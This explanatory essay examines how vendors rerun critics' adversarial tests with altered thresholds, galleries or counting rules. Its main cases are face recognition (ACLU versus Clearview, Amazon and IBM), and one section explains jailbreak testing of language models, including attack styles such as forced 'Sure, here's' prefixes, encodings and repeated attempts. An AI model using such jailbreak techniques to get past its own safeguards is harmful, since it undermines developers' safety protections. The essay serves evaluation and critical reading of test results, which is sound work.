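# Reusing a critic's test with changed settings to report a favorable result

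## What a test built to find failures can show, and what changes when it is rerun

Critics of AI systems build tests to show that the systems fail. Sometimes the company tested, or a rival, reruns such a test with different settings and reports success. In 2018 Amazon's face recognition service, Rekognition, wrongly matched 28 of the 535 members of Congress with arrest photos of other people, Snow (2018) reported for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*. In October 2019 a three-member panel used what Lippman, Cassimatis and Renn (2019), in *Accuracy Test Report*, called "the same basic methodology" to test another company's product, the Clearview AI face search engine, and rated it "100% accurate".

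The ACLU ran an adversarial test, meaning one designed to find or display a system's failures rather than estimate its average performance. The format of such a test is its recognizable outline, in this case searching for lawmakers in a face database. The settings are the many choices the tester makes within that format, such as which database to search and how similar two faces must be to count as a match. A changed rerun keeps the format or name of a critic's test but alters at least one setting.

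### Showing a failure and showing its absence

A single wrong match, even from an unrepresentative sample, proves that Rekognition makes wrong matches at the settings the ACLU used. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, note that testers often use red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults) as this kind of "existence proof", which supplies examples without trying to count them. Someone still has to confirm that the failure is real, because a careless grader can mark a harmless answer as harmful. The ACLU's result of 28 in 535 is not an estimate of how often police would get a false match with other photos and settings.

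A clean result needs more support, since a system can pass because it lacks the flaw or because the test missed it. In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2026) requires that the result agree with the claim and that the test would, with high probability, have given a worse result if the claim were false.

Part of that probability is simple arithmetic. If a model gives a harmful answer to a share *p* of a kind of request, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent requests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out for 520 requests, the size of the widely used AdvBench set. A model that fails once in a hundred requests has only a 0.5% chance of showing no failures, so a clean result is good evidence against a failure rate that high. A model that fails once in a thousand has a 59% chance of showing none.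 After zero failures in 520 requests, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 0.57%, or about one in 174. This limit assumes the requests are independent, but many test sets consist largely of paraphrases of a few originals, which makes the effective number of requests smaller.

Passes still provide some evidence, though. By Kaur's figures, zero failures in 520 is about fourteen times likelier from a model with a 0.5% failure rate than from one with a 1% rate, which is a substantial update. For rates of 0.05% and 0.1%, the factor drops to about 1.3, so the same result provides almost no evidence about failures that rare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no risks does not imply that the risks are low, particularly when the testers had little access or few resources. A pass amounts to proof only in special cases. *Testing can show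 the presence of bugs but not the absence* gives the example of a program that accepts so few inputs that a tester can try every one.

Kaur measures evidence by how much more likely a result is under one hypothesis than under another. Mayo thinks this is not enough, because the ratio ignores how the tester arrived at the result. Under both approaches, a pass carries no weight if a flawed system would pass as often as a sound one. But Mayo's objection matters when a test is rerun. A company that tries ten thresholds and publishes the best run has given a flawed system ten chances to pass, and the published run looks exactly like an honest single attempt.

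### How a face search works

A face search compares a photo of someone, called the probe, with a set of stored photos, called the gallery. The software converts each face into a list of numbers and scores each stored photo by comparing its list with the probe's. More similar faces get higher scores, and the software ranks the stored photos by score.

Somebody always comes first in that ranking, even if the person in the probe is not in the gallery. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) describes the usual safeguard, which is to report a match only if its score is above a threshold. Where to set that threshold is a policy choice. In *Face Recognition*, a presentation from the US standards agency NIST, Grother (2026) explains that an investigator may set it to zero and look through a list of candidates, while an automated system needs a threshold high enough that it can act on a match without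 a person checking.

A search is mated if the person in the probe is in the gallery, and non-mated if not. The two types of search can go wrong in different ways, so each has its own error rate:

- The miss rate is the share of mated searches that fail to return the right person.
- The false positive identification rate is the share of non-mated searches that return at least one wrong person.

In an invented example, a tester runs twenty searches, ten mated and ten non-mated. At a threshold of 80, all ten mated searches return the right person, and three of the ten non-mated searches return a stranger. The miss rate is 0% and the false positive identification rate is 30%. At a threshold of 90, no search returns a stranger, but two of the mated searches fail to return the right person, so the miss rate is 20% and the false positive identification rate is 0%. If the tester goes back to 80 and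 leaves out the non-mated searches, the same software scores ten out of ten.

Real systems can do much better than this, but the threshold still matters. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) covers 3,513 mated and 3,914 non-mated searches of about 180,000 photos, nearly all of them police custody pictures. With no threshold, every mated search put the right person first. The highest score in any non-mated search was 3,051 and the lowest score for a true match was 3,981, so any threshold between them produced no errors. At a threshold of 1,000, every non-mated search returned a wrong person. At 7,727, there were no false positives, but 5% of mated searches missed the right person. The photos were generally good, and the laboratory cautioned that worse ones can shift the scores and may require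 a different threshold.

Gallery size matters too. Many systems compare the probe with each stored photo separately, and for these NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the formula

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^*N*

where FPIR is the false positive identification rate, FMR is the chance that photos of two different people score above the threshold, and *N* is the number of photos in the gallery. If that chance is one in a million, a non-mated search of 25,000 photos returns a stranger about 2.5% of the time, and a search of a million photos about 63% of the time. Some algorithms adjust their scores so that the rate stays constant as the gallery grows.

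### How a jailbreak test works

Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a phishing website. A jailbreak is an input written to make the model comply anyway. Many jailbreaks require only an ordinary chat window. MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, describes attacks that consist of one carefully worded prompt.

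A jailbreak test starts from a list of harmful requests. The tester applies an attack to each, such as adding an instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here's" or putting the request into a computer encoding. The altered request goes to the system under test, which consists of the model, any instructions the developer has added, and any filters on what goes in or comes out. A judge then decides whether the response counts as a failure. The judge may be a person, a simple program that looks for certain words, or another language model. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that the judge decides produced the forbidden behavior, under a stated counting rule.

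The counting rule is easy to overlook. In an invented example where the model never changes, it refuses ten requests when a user asks plainly, and a tester then attacks each one five times. The first attempt works for two of the requests, and at least one of the five works for six. The attack success rate is 20% if only first attempts count and 60% if any success counts. The first judge accepted anything short of a refusal. If a second judge requires usable instructions and rejects three of the six, the rate falls to 30%. If the developer then puts a filter in front of the model that blocks all ten requests, the rate falls to zero.

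Differences this large occur in practice. Chu and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.31 for Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat on 160 requests, with one attempt each and no attack. Chouldechova and colleagues later sent the same requests fifty times each, counted a request as a success if any of the fifty responses qualified, and got 0.83. They also used a different judge and a setting that makes the model's output unusually random, so repetition may not explain the whole gap, but they needed no clever attack to reach the higher rate. Kaur makes the general point that a harm rate depends on the procedure, the scoring rule and the sampling as well as the model, so changing any of the first three changes the rate even when the model stays the same.

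A tester can isolate the effect of an attack by keeping everything else the same. MLCommons starts with a standard set of prompts that models refuse under normal use, because otherwise a harmful answer might have nothing to do with the attack. It then compares the share of acceptable answers with and without the attack, using the same evaluators for both. MLCommons found that none of 39 models scored as well under attack as on its ordinary safety rating. It also helps to run several systems through the same test. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI reported that two of the four models it tested failed and two passed, which shows that the test could detect failure. FAR.AI qualified the passes by stating that it had found no universal jailbreak for those two models below an estimated cost of $14,000.

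### Four kinds of rerun

Not every rerun is suspect. Some are good practice, and a critic's original test may have faults that someone ought to fix.

An exact replication keeps every setting the same, either to check the first result or to put another system through the same test. The National Physical Laboratory ran a nearly exact replication in 2025, when it tested Idemia's algorithm on images that the Metropolitan Police had collected for a 2022 evaluation of a different vendor's product. An exact replication may be impossible across vendors because each uses its own scale of scores. Grother lists strong matches of the same face that score 6,803.72 on one developer's algorithm and 0.4118 on another's, so a threshold set for one cannot be used unchanged for the other.

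A correction repairs a fault in the original test. It will often favor the company, and that alone is not a reason to distrust it. Chouldechova and colleagues mention a study whose judge flagged as harmful some responses that contained only an end-of-text marker. The researchers rightly filtered those responses out, which lowers the attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues also found that the 160 "harmful" requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. A company would have a good reason to drop that request from a rerun, and doing so would improve its score.

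An adaptation changes the test to fit a new use. The ACLU of Northern California's *Facial Recognition Technology Falsely Identifies 26 California Legislators with Mugshots* describes how the ACLU adapted its own format, searching for state legislators among 25,000 arrest photos while warning against face recognition in police body cameras. An adaptation can be reasonable and still produce a number that shouldn't be compared with the original one.

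The remaining kind of change removes the chance of failing. Leaving out the non-mated searches does this for false positives. In a jailbreak test, a developer could do the same by blocking the exact wording of some published attacks and then rerunning only those attacks. The result would be true, but it would be almost no evidence of how the model handles reworded attacks.

One rerun can be several of these at once. A company might replace a faulty judge, which is a correction, and in the same run cut the number of attempts from fifty to one. Clearview's test added two state legislatures and searched the company's own database, which could pass for adapting the test to how customers use the product. The ACLU objected in *Hey Clearview, Your Misleading PR Campaign Doesn't Make Your Face Surveillance Product* that the test didn't show what happens when the person isn't in the database.

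The ACLU also accused Clearview of "manufacturing endorsements". Manufacturing a result means choosing the settings in order to get it, and documents rarely prove that because they usually record, at best, what a tester did and seldom why. Clearview's chief executive disagreed, telling BuzzFeed News that the much larger database had made the test harder. Clearview did use the result commercially, since BuzzFeed News found the panel's report in a pitch to a Florida police department, but a sales pitch is not evidence of how anyone picked the settings. It is much easier to establish how a setting affected the result than why someone chose it, and knowing the effect is usually enough to decide how far to trust the number.

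That suggests an order for the checks. For a face recognition result, the first check is who is in the gallery, because that determines which errors can occur. The threshold and any cases the tester left out come next, and only then can the two results be put on one scale, if they can be at all. For a jailbreak result, the points to compare are the requests, the attack, the safeguards, the number of attempts and the judge. For a company's own safety report, the checks also cover added instructions, omitted conditions and modified questions. The reader can then ask whether the system could still have failed the changed test. The answer often depends on what the company disclosed, so disclosure comes next, and the right to use the test's name and the law on such claims come last.

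## Check who is in the database: the ACLU test and Clearview's version of it

The ACLU put 25,000 publicly available arrest photos into a Rekognition database and searched it for every sitting member of the House and Senate, using public photos of the members. It kept Amazon's default settings, including a match threshold of 80%. The test cost $12.33, Snow wrote. Rekognition wrongly matched three senators and 25 representatives with people in the arrest photos.

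Amazon objected the same day. In Axios' *Why it matters*, a spokesperson said that an 80% threshold was acceptable for photos of hot dogs and chairs but not for identifying people, and that Amazon guides police customers to use at least 95%. Amazon later reran the test at a stricter threshold.

Of the 28 false matches, 11 (nearly 40%) were people of color, who made up about 20% of Congress. A proportional share would have been five or six. If each false match had a 20% chance of being a person of color, luck would produce 11 or more about 1.5% of the time.

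It is harder to say how much of the gap came from the software. NIST, in *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), explains that a group's false positive rate depends partly on how many of its members are in the gallery, because each one is another chance of a false match. Snow gave no racial breakdown of the 25,000 arrest photos, and if people of color were overrepresented among them, that could account for part of the gap. Software can also contribute. In one NIST example, the false positive rate was about 19 times higher for West African women than for East European women, even though the gallery held fewer than half as many West African women.

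The ACLU's test also presumed that no member of Congress was among the arrest photos. A program that never reported a match would therefore have gotten a perfect score, so the test could not measure how often Rekognition finds someone who is in the database.

### What Clearview's panel did

Clearview's report came out fifteen months later. Lippman and colleagues began by describing the ACLU's test and complaining that its threshold was too low for police work. They then described their own test, which went as follows:

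1. The panel took publicly available photos of 834 legislators. These were the 535 members of Congress, 119 members of the California legislature and 180 members of the Texas legislature.
2. A program submitted the photos to Clearview automatically. The panel said that this made the test reproducible and limited human error.
3. Clearview compared each photo with its entire database of 2.8 billion images, which it had collected from the public internet. Clearview fixes its threshold at 99.6%, and users cannot change it.
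4. For each legislator, the panel took the two top-ranked results.
5. The three panelists decided whether each result showed the right person. They did this by eye, by looking at the web page the image came from, or both. Some of those pages had disappeared, and in some cases the panel used a saved copy.

The panel found no incorrect matches. The search for one Texas representative returned arrest photos, but these were correct because the representative had been arrested. This also suggests a possible minor problem with the ACLU's design, since a set of arrest photos can include a lawmaker, and matching that lawmaker to their own photo would not be an error.

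Lippman and colleagues didn't report the number of results they reviewed (two per legislator would be 1,668), the similarity scores, or any breakdown by race or sex. They also didn't explain whether the panelists judged separately or ever disagreed. Adam Harvey, a researcher on face recognition and privacy, told Haskins and Mac, the BuzzFeed News reporters who obtained the report, that it did not contain enough information to validate the claim.

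Harvey also pointed out that nobody on the panel seemed to have experience with face recognition. Jonathan Lippman is a former chief judge of New York State, Nicholas Cassimatis is an AI researcher who once led Samsung's North American AI research, and Aaron Renn is an urban analyst. Lippman told Haskins and Mac that a Clearview founder he already knew had introduced him to the company. Cassimatis had met its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, through a mutual friend. Both said they had worked unpaid, but Renn did not reply.

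The lack of experience probably did little harm to the judging, since most people can tell whether two photos show the same politician, especially with the source page open. It mattered more for the test's design, because a specialist would likely have asked who was in the gallery.

| | ACLU, July 2018 | Clearview's panel, October 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Amazon Rekognition | Clearview AI |
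| People searched for | 535 members of Congress | 834 federal and state legislators |
| Gallery | 25,000 arrest photos | 2.8 billion images from the web |
| Were those people in the gallery? | Presumably not | Yes |
| Threshold | 80%, Amazon's default | 99.6%, fixed by Clearview |
| What counted as an error | Any match | A wrong person among the top two results |
| Errors found | 28 people wrongly matched | None |

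The two thresholds can't be compared directly, because each developer has its own scale of scores, and NIST warns that a score is not a probability of a match. A threshold of 99.6% on Clearview's scale could be stricter or looser than 80% on Amazon's, and nothing in the panel's report shows which.

### People who are present and people who are absent

The table's row on who was in the gallery matters most. As far as anyone knows, all of the ACLU's searches were non-mated, so any match was a mistake. The panel's own result shows that all of Clearview's searches were mated, because Clearview could not have returned a correct photo of every legislator without having those photos in its gallery.

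The panel therefore measured whether the search finds the right person when that person is in the database, but not whether it wrongly matches someone who isn't. None of Clearview's 834 searches tested for the kind of error the ACLU counted, so its result of 0 errors can't be compared with the ACLU's 28 errors in 535 searches.

Clearview's test could still have gone wrong if a stranger among the 2.8 billion images resembled a legislator closely enough to reach the top two. But the stranger's photo would have had to outscore all but one of the legislator's own photos. If a senator has 200 photos online, some of them will probably have much the same pose, lighting and age as the probe. Haskins and Mac noted that the photos the panel submitted may already have been in the database, in which case the software only had to match a picture with itself.

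The panel also ignored every result below second place. Clearview returns every image it counts as a match, so an investigator could see a stranger in fifth place who would not have affected the panel's score. Even a program with no threshold, which always returned the closest faces however poor the resemblance, could have scored 100%. That program would also return strangers for every suspect who had no photos online.

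How much this matters depends on how often police search for people who are not in the database. NIST, in *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), calls a test closed-set if everyone searched for is in the database and open-set if some people are not. It says real uses are almost always open-set. For example, police searching arrest photos are sometimes looking for a suspect who has never been arrested. One exception is a cruise ship that has enrolled all its passengers. NIST complained that too many academic benchmarks run only closed-set searches.

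Clearview could answer that its gallery is so large that almost everybody is in it, which would make its product more like the cruise ship. That may be true for many suspects, but the panel's test doesn't show whether it is. The panel gave the number of images but not the number of people in them, and legislators are an especially poor group to generalize from because being photographed is part of their job. A fairer sample would have included people with one old photo online and people with none.

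Clearview could also have run a simpler test by loading 25,000 arrest photos into a separate gallery and searching it for members of Congress, as the ACLU did. If its threshold was as strict as the 99.6% figure makes it sound, it might well have done better than Rekognition.

### Why a larger gallery isn't simply harder

Ton-That told Haskins and Mac that Clearview had scored 100% at a "higher level of difficulty" because its database was more than 100,000 times larger than the ACLU's.

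He would be right if the test had included people who weren't in the database, because a larger database usually produces more false positives. Reliably finding no match for those people among 2.8 billion images would be far more impressive than doing so among 25,000.

For people who are present, size matters much less. NIST tested its most accurate algorithm on mugshots with one photo stored per person. The algorithm failed to put the right person first in 0.26% of searches of a 640,000-person gallery, and in 0.31% of searches of a gallery of 12 million. A larger gallery does contain closer lookalikes, but most of them still score lower than a true match. NIST describes the growth in misses as roughly a power law,

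miss rate ≈ *aN*^*b*

where *N* is the number of people in the gallery, *a* is a constant for the algorithm, and *b* is about 0.06 for some of the more accurate algorithms. Clearview's database was 112,000 times the size of the ACLU's, and 112,000^0.06 is about 2. If the relationship held that far outside the range NIST tested, all that extra size would only double the miss rate. An algorithm that missed one person in a thousand would miss two.

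Even that overstates the difficulty, because it assumes that each person has only one photo in the gallery, however large the gallery gets. A gallery collected from the web also gains more photos of the same people as it grows. NIST found that storing several photos of each person cut the miss rate by as much as half, partly because the most recent photo is sometimes a poor one. Few people have more photos online than members of Congress. So the larger gallery may have made the panel's question easier to answer, while making the test much harder for a question the panel didn't ask.

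### The other objections

Besides the problem of people missing from the database, Snow raised with Haskins and Mac whether errors would be worse for people of color. He also objected to the photos. He said an officer investigating a crime rarely has a clear headshot of the suspect, so Clearview should submit to independent testing under realistic conditions.

NIST's figures suggest that these objections compound each other. In its 2018 tests, one Microsoft algorithm failed to put the right person first in 0.3% of mugshot searches and in 3.3% of searches with news and amateur photos. NIST then raised the threshold until only one in 100 searches for people not in the gallery returned a stranger. The miss rate rose to 1.2% for the mugshots and to 34.4% for the news and amateur photos. True matches often get low scores when photos are poor, so a threshold strict enough to prevent false matches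 for people outside the gallery also discards many correct answers. Clear photos of people who are certainly in the gallery avoid both difficulties. The best current algorithms do much better, but the ones NIST tested date from only a year before Clearview's test.

Liz O'Sullivan, then technology director at the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, had a different complaint, which applies to the ACLU's test as much as to Clearview's rerun. She thought the ACLU's method was effective for showing that a system has deficiencies, but nowhere near sufficient for assessing the accuracy of a commercial product. On this view, even a faithful copy of the test would not have supported a claim of 100% accuracy. This seems right, since an adversarial test is not meant to estimate average performance.

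O'Sullivan also doubted the panel's statement that accuracy was consistent across all racial and demographic groups, because 834 lawmakers don't represent the population. Ton-That replied that the test had covered every demographic group found in the general population. Each group may have had some members in the sample, though the panel didn't count them. But the ACLU reported a disparity in how often the software matched people who were not in the gallery with strangers. A test in which everyone was in the gallery could not have detected that disparity, however many groups it covered.

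Ton-That also said that Clearview had used the same photos as the ACLU. The panel described the photos only as publicly available images, and an election had changed the membership of Congress between the two tests, so the two sets of faces may have differed somewhat. Any such difference matters far less than the change of gallery.

The 100% figure replaced an earlier one with a similar limitation. Haskins and Mac reported that Clearview told the Atlanta police in the summer of 2019 that it was 98.6% accurate on MegaFace, a University of Washington benchmark with a million faces. Clearview later acknowledged that nobody independent had verified this, and it declined to show BuzzFeed News the results. NIST describes the main MegaFace measure as how often the right person is ranked first, so it also covers only people who are in the gallery.

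Clearview kept using the panel's report after the criticism. In May 2020 its lawyer, Ekeland (2020), attached the report to a letter answering questions from Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts, one of the 28 members of Congress whom Rekognition had wrongly matched.

### What NIST found later

When the ACLU criticized the report in February 2020, it also said there was no indication that Clearview had ever submitted to rigorous testing. Clearview did so the following year, starting with NIST's one-to-one test, which checks whether two photos show the same person, as a phone does when it unlocks. Techdirt's *Clearview's Facial Recognition AI One Of The Best In The Business* (2021) pointed out that Clearview does not sell that feature. In November 2021 NIST published results from its one-to-many test, which is much closer to a police search.

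Clearview AI (2021) announced that its algorithm had matched mugshots with 99.85% accuracy in a gallery of 12 million photos, and visa photos with 99.86% accuracy in a gallery of 1.6 million. It ranked in the top ten of 328 algorithms worldwide in every category of what NIST calls investigation mode.

This is far better evidence than the panel's report. NIST runs every developer's software on the same photos and withholds the mugshots from developers so they can't train on them. But the 99.85% figure still measures what the panel tested, not what the ACLU tested. It means the algorithm failed to put the right person first in 0.15% of mated searches. Investigation mode has no threshold, so its false positive rate is 100%, as NIST's 2019 report notes.

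Ton-That (2022), in *Response from Clearview AI*, described the result as picking the correct face out of a "lineup of 12 million photos" and contrasted it with eyewitness lineups, which he blamed for most wrongful convictions. But an innocent person can be convicted when the culprit isn't in the lineup and the witness picks someone anyway. The comparison leaves out this risk, since the 99.85% covers only searches in which the correct face was in the database.

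Ton-That also wrote that NIST's tests showed "no detectable racial bias", citing accuracy above 99% for all demographic groups in the one-to-one test. Accuracy above 99% doesn't rule out large differences in error rates between groups. If the software wrongly matched one group 0.01% of the time and another 0.5% of the time, it would be more than 99% accurate for both, but the second group would be falsely matched fifty times as often.

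NIST runs the test that Clearview's panel left out. In its "identification mode," NIST sets a threshold using searches for people who are not in the database (non-mated searches), then counts how many searches for people who are in it (mated searches) still succeed. The New York Times, quoted by Techdirt, reported in 2021 that Clearview performed less well in a version of the test that simulates controlling access to a building, where the software has to turn strangers away.

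Clearview submitted a more recent algorithm in June 2024, and NIST's *clearviewai_002* gives its standing as of March 2026. With frontal mugshots and a gallery of 1.6 million people, it ranked 66th of 547 algorithms in investigation mode, missing 0.08% of people compared with 0.04% for the best algorithm. In identification mode, it ranked 84th. With the threshold set so that 0.3% of searches for people not in the gallery returned a false match, it missed 0.23% of people who were in the gallery, compared with 0.05% for the best.

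Clearview's ranking fell because other developers improved faster. On visa photos with the same gallery size, its miss rate in investigation mode fell from 0.14% in 2021 to 0.12% for the newer algorithm, while its rank dropped from the top ten to 20th.

The identification result is the best evidence that Clearview's technology can reject nearly all people who are absent from the database and still find nearly all who are present, at least with good photos. The 2019 test did not measure this ability. At the same false positive rate, the software missed 12.9% of those present when given profile photos and 6.6% when given photos from an immigration kiosk. The false positive rate also varied by sex and age. When NIST applied a fixed threshold to a separate set of border photos, the share of absent people whom the software matched with a stranger ranged from 0.06% to 1.33% across these groups.

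So Clearview may well have had an accurate product in 2019, but the test it cited did not show this, and NIST's later results cannot show it because they concern different software. Biometric Update's *Clearview enters NIST biometric accuracy test with a splash amid image struggle* reports that in October 2021 Ton-That said Clearview was still rolling out the algorithm NIST had tested. NIST's results also don't give the false positive rate of the service police use now. The 99.85% result came from a gallery of 12 million photos, and by late 2021 Clearview was advertising a database of more than 10 billion images, over 800 times that size. NIST also chose its own threshold for each test instead of using the one Clearview sets for its customers.

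## Check the threshold and the cases left out: Amazon and IBM

Amazon answered the ACLU with its own test, which Matt Wood described in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (Wood, 2018) on July 27, the day after the ACLU published its result. Wood ran artificial intelligence at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division. Amazon searched for all members of Congress among more than 850,000 faces from an academic dataset, set the threshold at 99%, and reported no misidentifications.

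The threshold got most of the attention, but it wasn't the only difference from the ACLU's test:

- The threshold rose from 80% to 99%.
- The gallery grew from 25,000 faces to more than 850,000, about 34 times as many.
- The gallery held faces from an academic dataset instead of arrest photos. The two sets may differ in the age, sex and race of the people and in the quality of the pictures.
- The photos of the members may have differed. Both tests used public photos, but the ACLU had not published its set, so Amazon could not copy it exactly.
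- The company that sells the software ran the test, instead of a critic.

The higher threshold made the test easier to pass, but the larger gallery made it harder, and Amazon still got zero false matches. The effect of using different faces is unknown.

Amazon's rerun was much better than Clearview's. As far as anyone knows, the members of Congress weren't in Amazon's gallery, so each search could have produced the kind of error that the ACLU counted. But like the ACLU, Amazon reported no miss rate, so a program that never returns a match would have passed. Amazon could have added a different photo of each member to the gallery and counted how many searches found the right person at the 99% threshold.

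The zero false matches also left the ACLU's finding about race unanswered, and Gizmodo Australia noted that Wood's post didn't specifically rebut it. Without false matches, there is no disparity to measure, so a reader can't tell whether the software treated the groups equally or the threshold was too high for a difference to show.

### Changing only the threshold

Amazon changed the threshold and the gallery together, so its test can't show the effect of the threshold alone. A bridge run, an extra run that changes one setting at a time between the old test and the new one, could show it. The closest thing to a bridge run came from outside Amazon in 2020, when the consumer technology website Comparitech used arrest photos again and reported results at several thresholds in *Amazon face recognition falsely matches 105 US and UK politicians*.

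Comparitech searched for 530 members of Congress and 1,429 members of the UK Parliament in four galleries of 25,000 randomly chosen arrest photos and averaged the results. At a threshold of 80%, Rekognition wrongly matched an average of 32 American and 73 British politicians. Comparitech gives the American rate as 13%, but 32 of 530 is 6%, the figure in Biometric Update's *Facial biometrics study suggests Amazon performance unchanged as Microsoft launches antibias tool*. The 6% rate is close to the ACLU's 5%. At 90% or higher, 12 politicians still had a false match, and at 95% none did.

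The galleries and the politicians stayed the same, so the fall to zero came from the threshold, which supports Amazon's main point. With no false matches among 1,959 people, Rekognition would probably wrongly match less than about 0.15% of such people at a 95% threshold, at least for galleries of this size. But Comparitech tested software almost two years newer than the version the ACLU tested, so the 2018 version may have needed a higher threshold to eliminate false matches.

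Comparitech also found a racial disparity. Six of the 12 politicians with a false match at 90% or higher were not white, although people of color made up about a fifth of Congress and a tenth of Parliament. Even if all 12 had been in Congress, six or more would be people of color by chance only about 2% of the time. The split at 80% would also be useful, because 12 is a small number and neither the ACLU nor Amazon had used a 90% threshold. Readers can count it from the spreadsheet Comparitech published of every match at 70% or higher. The makeup of the arrest photos could explain part of the disparity, as it could in the ACLU's test.

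Comparitech did not measure misses either. It said that doing so would have required adding different photos of the same politicians to the gallery, which went beyond recreating the ACLU's test.

### What a stricter threshold costs

How many correct matches a stricter threshold loses depends heavily on the photos. Gizmodo's *Defense of Amazon’s Face Recognition Tool Undermined* describes a slide from the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, which used Rekognition. The slide showed a correct match with a score of 96.03%, which a 99% threshold would have excluded.

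One slide can't show how often this happens. British police have figures for a whole national system, although it uses software from a different company, Cognitec. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. They raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%. Police forces complained about getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the change the following month.

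So three in four of the searches that used to return somebody now returned nobody. Some of the lost candidates were surely the wrong people, and nobody has published how many, so this isn't a miss rate. But it does show how many results a stricter threshold can remove when the photos come from security cameras and phones. The UK government's *Summary* (2025) reports that in the National Physical Laboratory's tests of the same software, more than 99% of searches for someone in the database found the right person at the setting police use. It gives no such figure for the stricter setting that the police dropped.

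With good photos, a high threshold can miss very few true matches. AWS later published a description of Rekognition's face matching as of October 2024, with results from iBeta, an outside laboratory. At a threshold of 95, the software recognized at least 99.97% of pairs showing the same person and rejected at least 99.9998% of pairs showing different people, in each of six groups defined by skin tone and sex. The photos were sharp, well lit and unobstructed, and the test compared pairs instead of searching a gallery. Still, the description gives both error rates at one stated threshold, which Amazon's 2018 rerun did not. AWS had by then stopped police from using the feature in criminal investigations.

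### Which threshold did police use?

Wood argued that the ACLU had tested the wrong setting. He described 80% as a default for general uses and recommended 99% for police. He also wrote that police almost always use the software to narrow the field and leave the decision to people. If police had followed the 99% recommendation, the test at that setting would be more relevant to them than the ACLU's.

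The ACLU (2018) replied that Amazon had gone from a default threshold of 80% to advising 95% and then 99% within 48 hours. In another statement, the ACLU added that Rekognition had only one default, and that Amazon's website showed 80% in an example of verifying users by their faces. This suggests that a customer could easily have missed the 99% advice, though it doesn't prove that the advice was new.

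The ACLU's best evidence was a post that Amazon published in June 2017, *Using Amazon Rekognition to Identify Persons of Interest for Law Enforcement*. In it, Adzima (2017), an analyst at the Washington County sheriff's office, explained how the office had built its system. The ACLU cited the post for a threshold of 85%. The post's code for the phone app sets the value to 0.85, but Rekognition's scores run from 0 to 100. If the service used that scale in 2017, the printed code would have set a threshold below 1% and filtered out almost nothing. The code for the web version doesn't specify a threshold.

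Adzima also described catching a man who had walked out of a hardware store without paying. The software returned four people with scores above 80%. Staff thought one looked familiar, and a detective found him on Facebook in the same hoodie. With a 99% threshold, the software might not have returned some or all of the four.

In early 2019, Gizmodo asked the sheriff's office, the only police customer Amazon had acknowledged, about Amazon's advice. A spokesperson answered, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." The spokesperson added that the office treated results as leads, not matches, and did not let investigators act on a lead alone.

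Amazon then told Gizmodo that police who used a threshold below 99% were not using the software irresponsibly. *About-Face*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), describes the sequence of events. Wood defended the office on Twitter, saying that people reviewed every lead. Amazon later issued guidelines in which it again told police to use 99%.

The sheriff's approach is defensible, since officers can weed out false matches. But neither the ACLU's test nor Amazon's measures how well that works, because neither included an officer. The sheriff's office came closer in an early test, in which a detective sent 20 photos of people whose identities he knew and staff who didn't know them picked the best-looking result for each. They were right 75% of the time. With 20 photos, the true figure could be from about 51% to 91%, and Adzima didn't say how many of the 20 people were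 in the database.

The ACLU showed that Rekognition made false matches at its default setting. Amazon showed that Rekognition could avoid them at a different setting, but Amazon's one known police customer didn't use that setting. Both results can be true, so Amazon's doesn't refute the ACLU's.

### IBM's answer to Gender Shades

When a candidate in a face search scores below the threshold, the system reports "no match", and the search still counts in the results. IBM instead used a threshold to decide which photos to count.

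It was responding to Gender Shades, an audit of software that guesses from a photo whether someone is male or female. Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research assembled 1,270 faces of lawmakers from three African and three Nordic countries, Quartz reported. In spring 2017 they ran the photos through products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii. All three did worst on darker-skinned women. IBM's had the highest error rate for this group, which MIT News put at 34.7%. For women with the darkest skin, two of the three products were wrong more than 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

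The auditors sent the companies their results before publishing them in February 2018. IBM replied that it had a new service trained on different data, and that in its own test on a similarly mixed set of images, the error rate for darker-skinned women was about 3.5%. IBM called this a "nearly tenfold increase in accuracy", meaning that the error rate had fallen to about a tenth. It repeated the claim in June.

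In August 2018 Buolamwini and a colleague, Deborah Raji, ran a follow-up audit with the original photos. They got 16.97% for IBM. When they looked into the difference, they found that IBM had counted only answers given with more than 99% confidence. The auditors had counted whichever answer the software rated more likely, however low its confidence.

| Test | IBM software | Images | Answers counted | Error, darker-skinned women |
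|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender Shades, 2017 | Old service | Auditors' set | All | 34.7% |
| Follow-up audit, August 2018 | New service | Auditors' set | All | 16.97% |
| IBM's test, reported February 2018 | New service | IBM's similar set | Above 99% confidence | 3.46% |

The follow-up makes it possible to split IBM's gain in two:

34.7 ÷ 16.97 ≈ 2.0

16.97 ÷ 3.46 ≈ 4.9

The error rate fell by about half when measured with the auditors' test both times. Switching to IBM's test lowered it by another factor of almost five, and together the two factors give IBM's tenfold gain.

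The second factor may not be entirely due to the 99% rule. The auditors had not given their images to any company, so IBM used its own, which may have been easier. IBM could also have changed the service between February and August. To settle this, someone would have to score the same set of answers, from one version of the service, under both rules.

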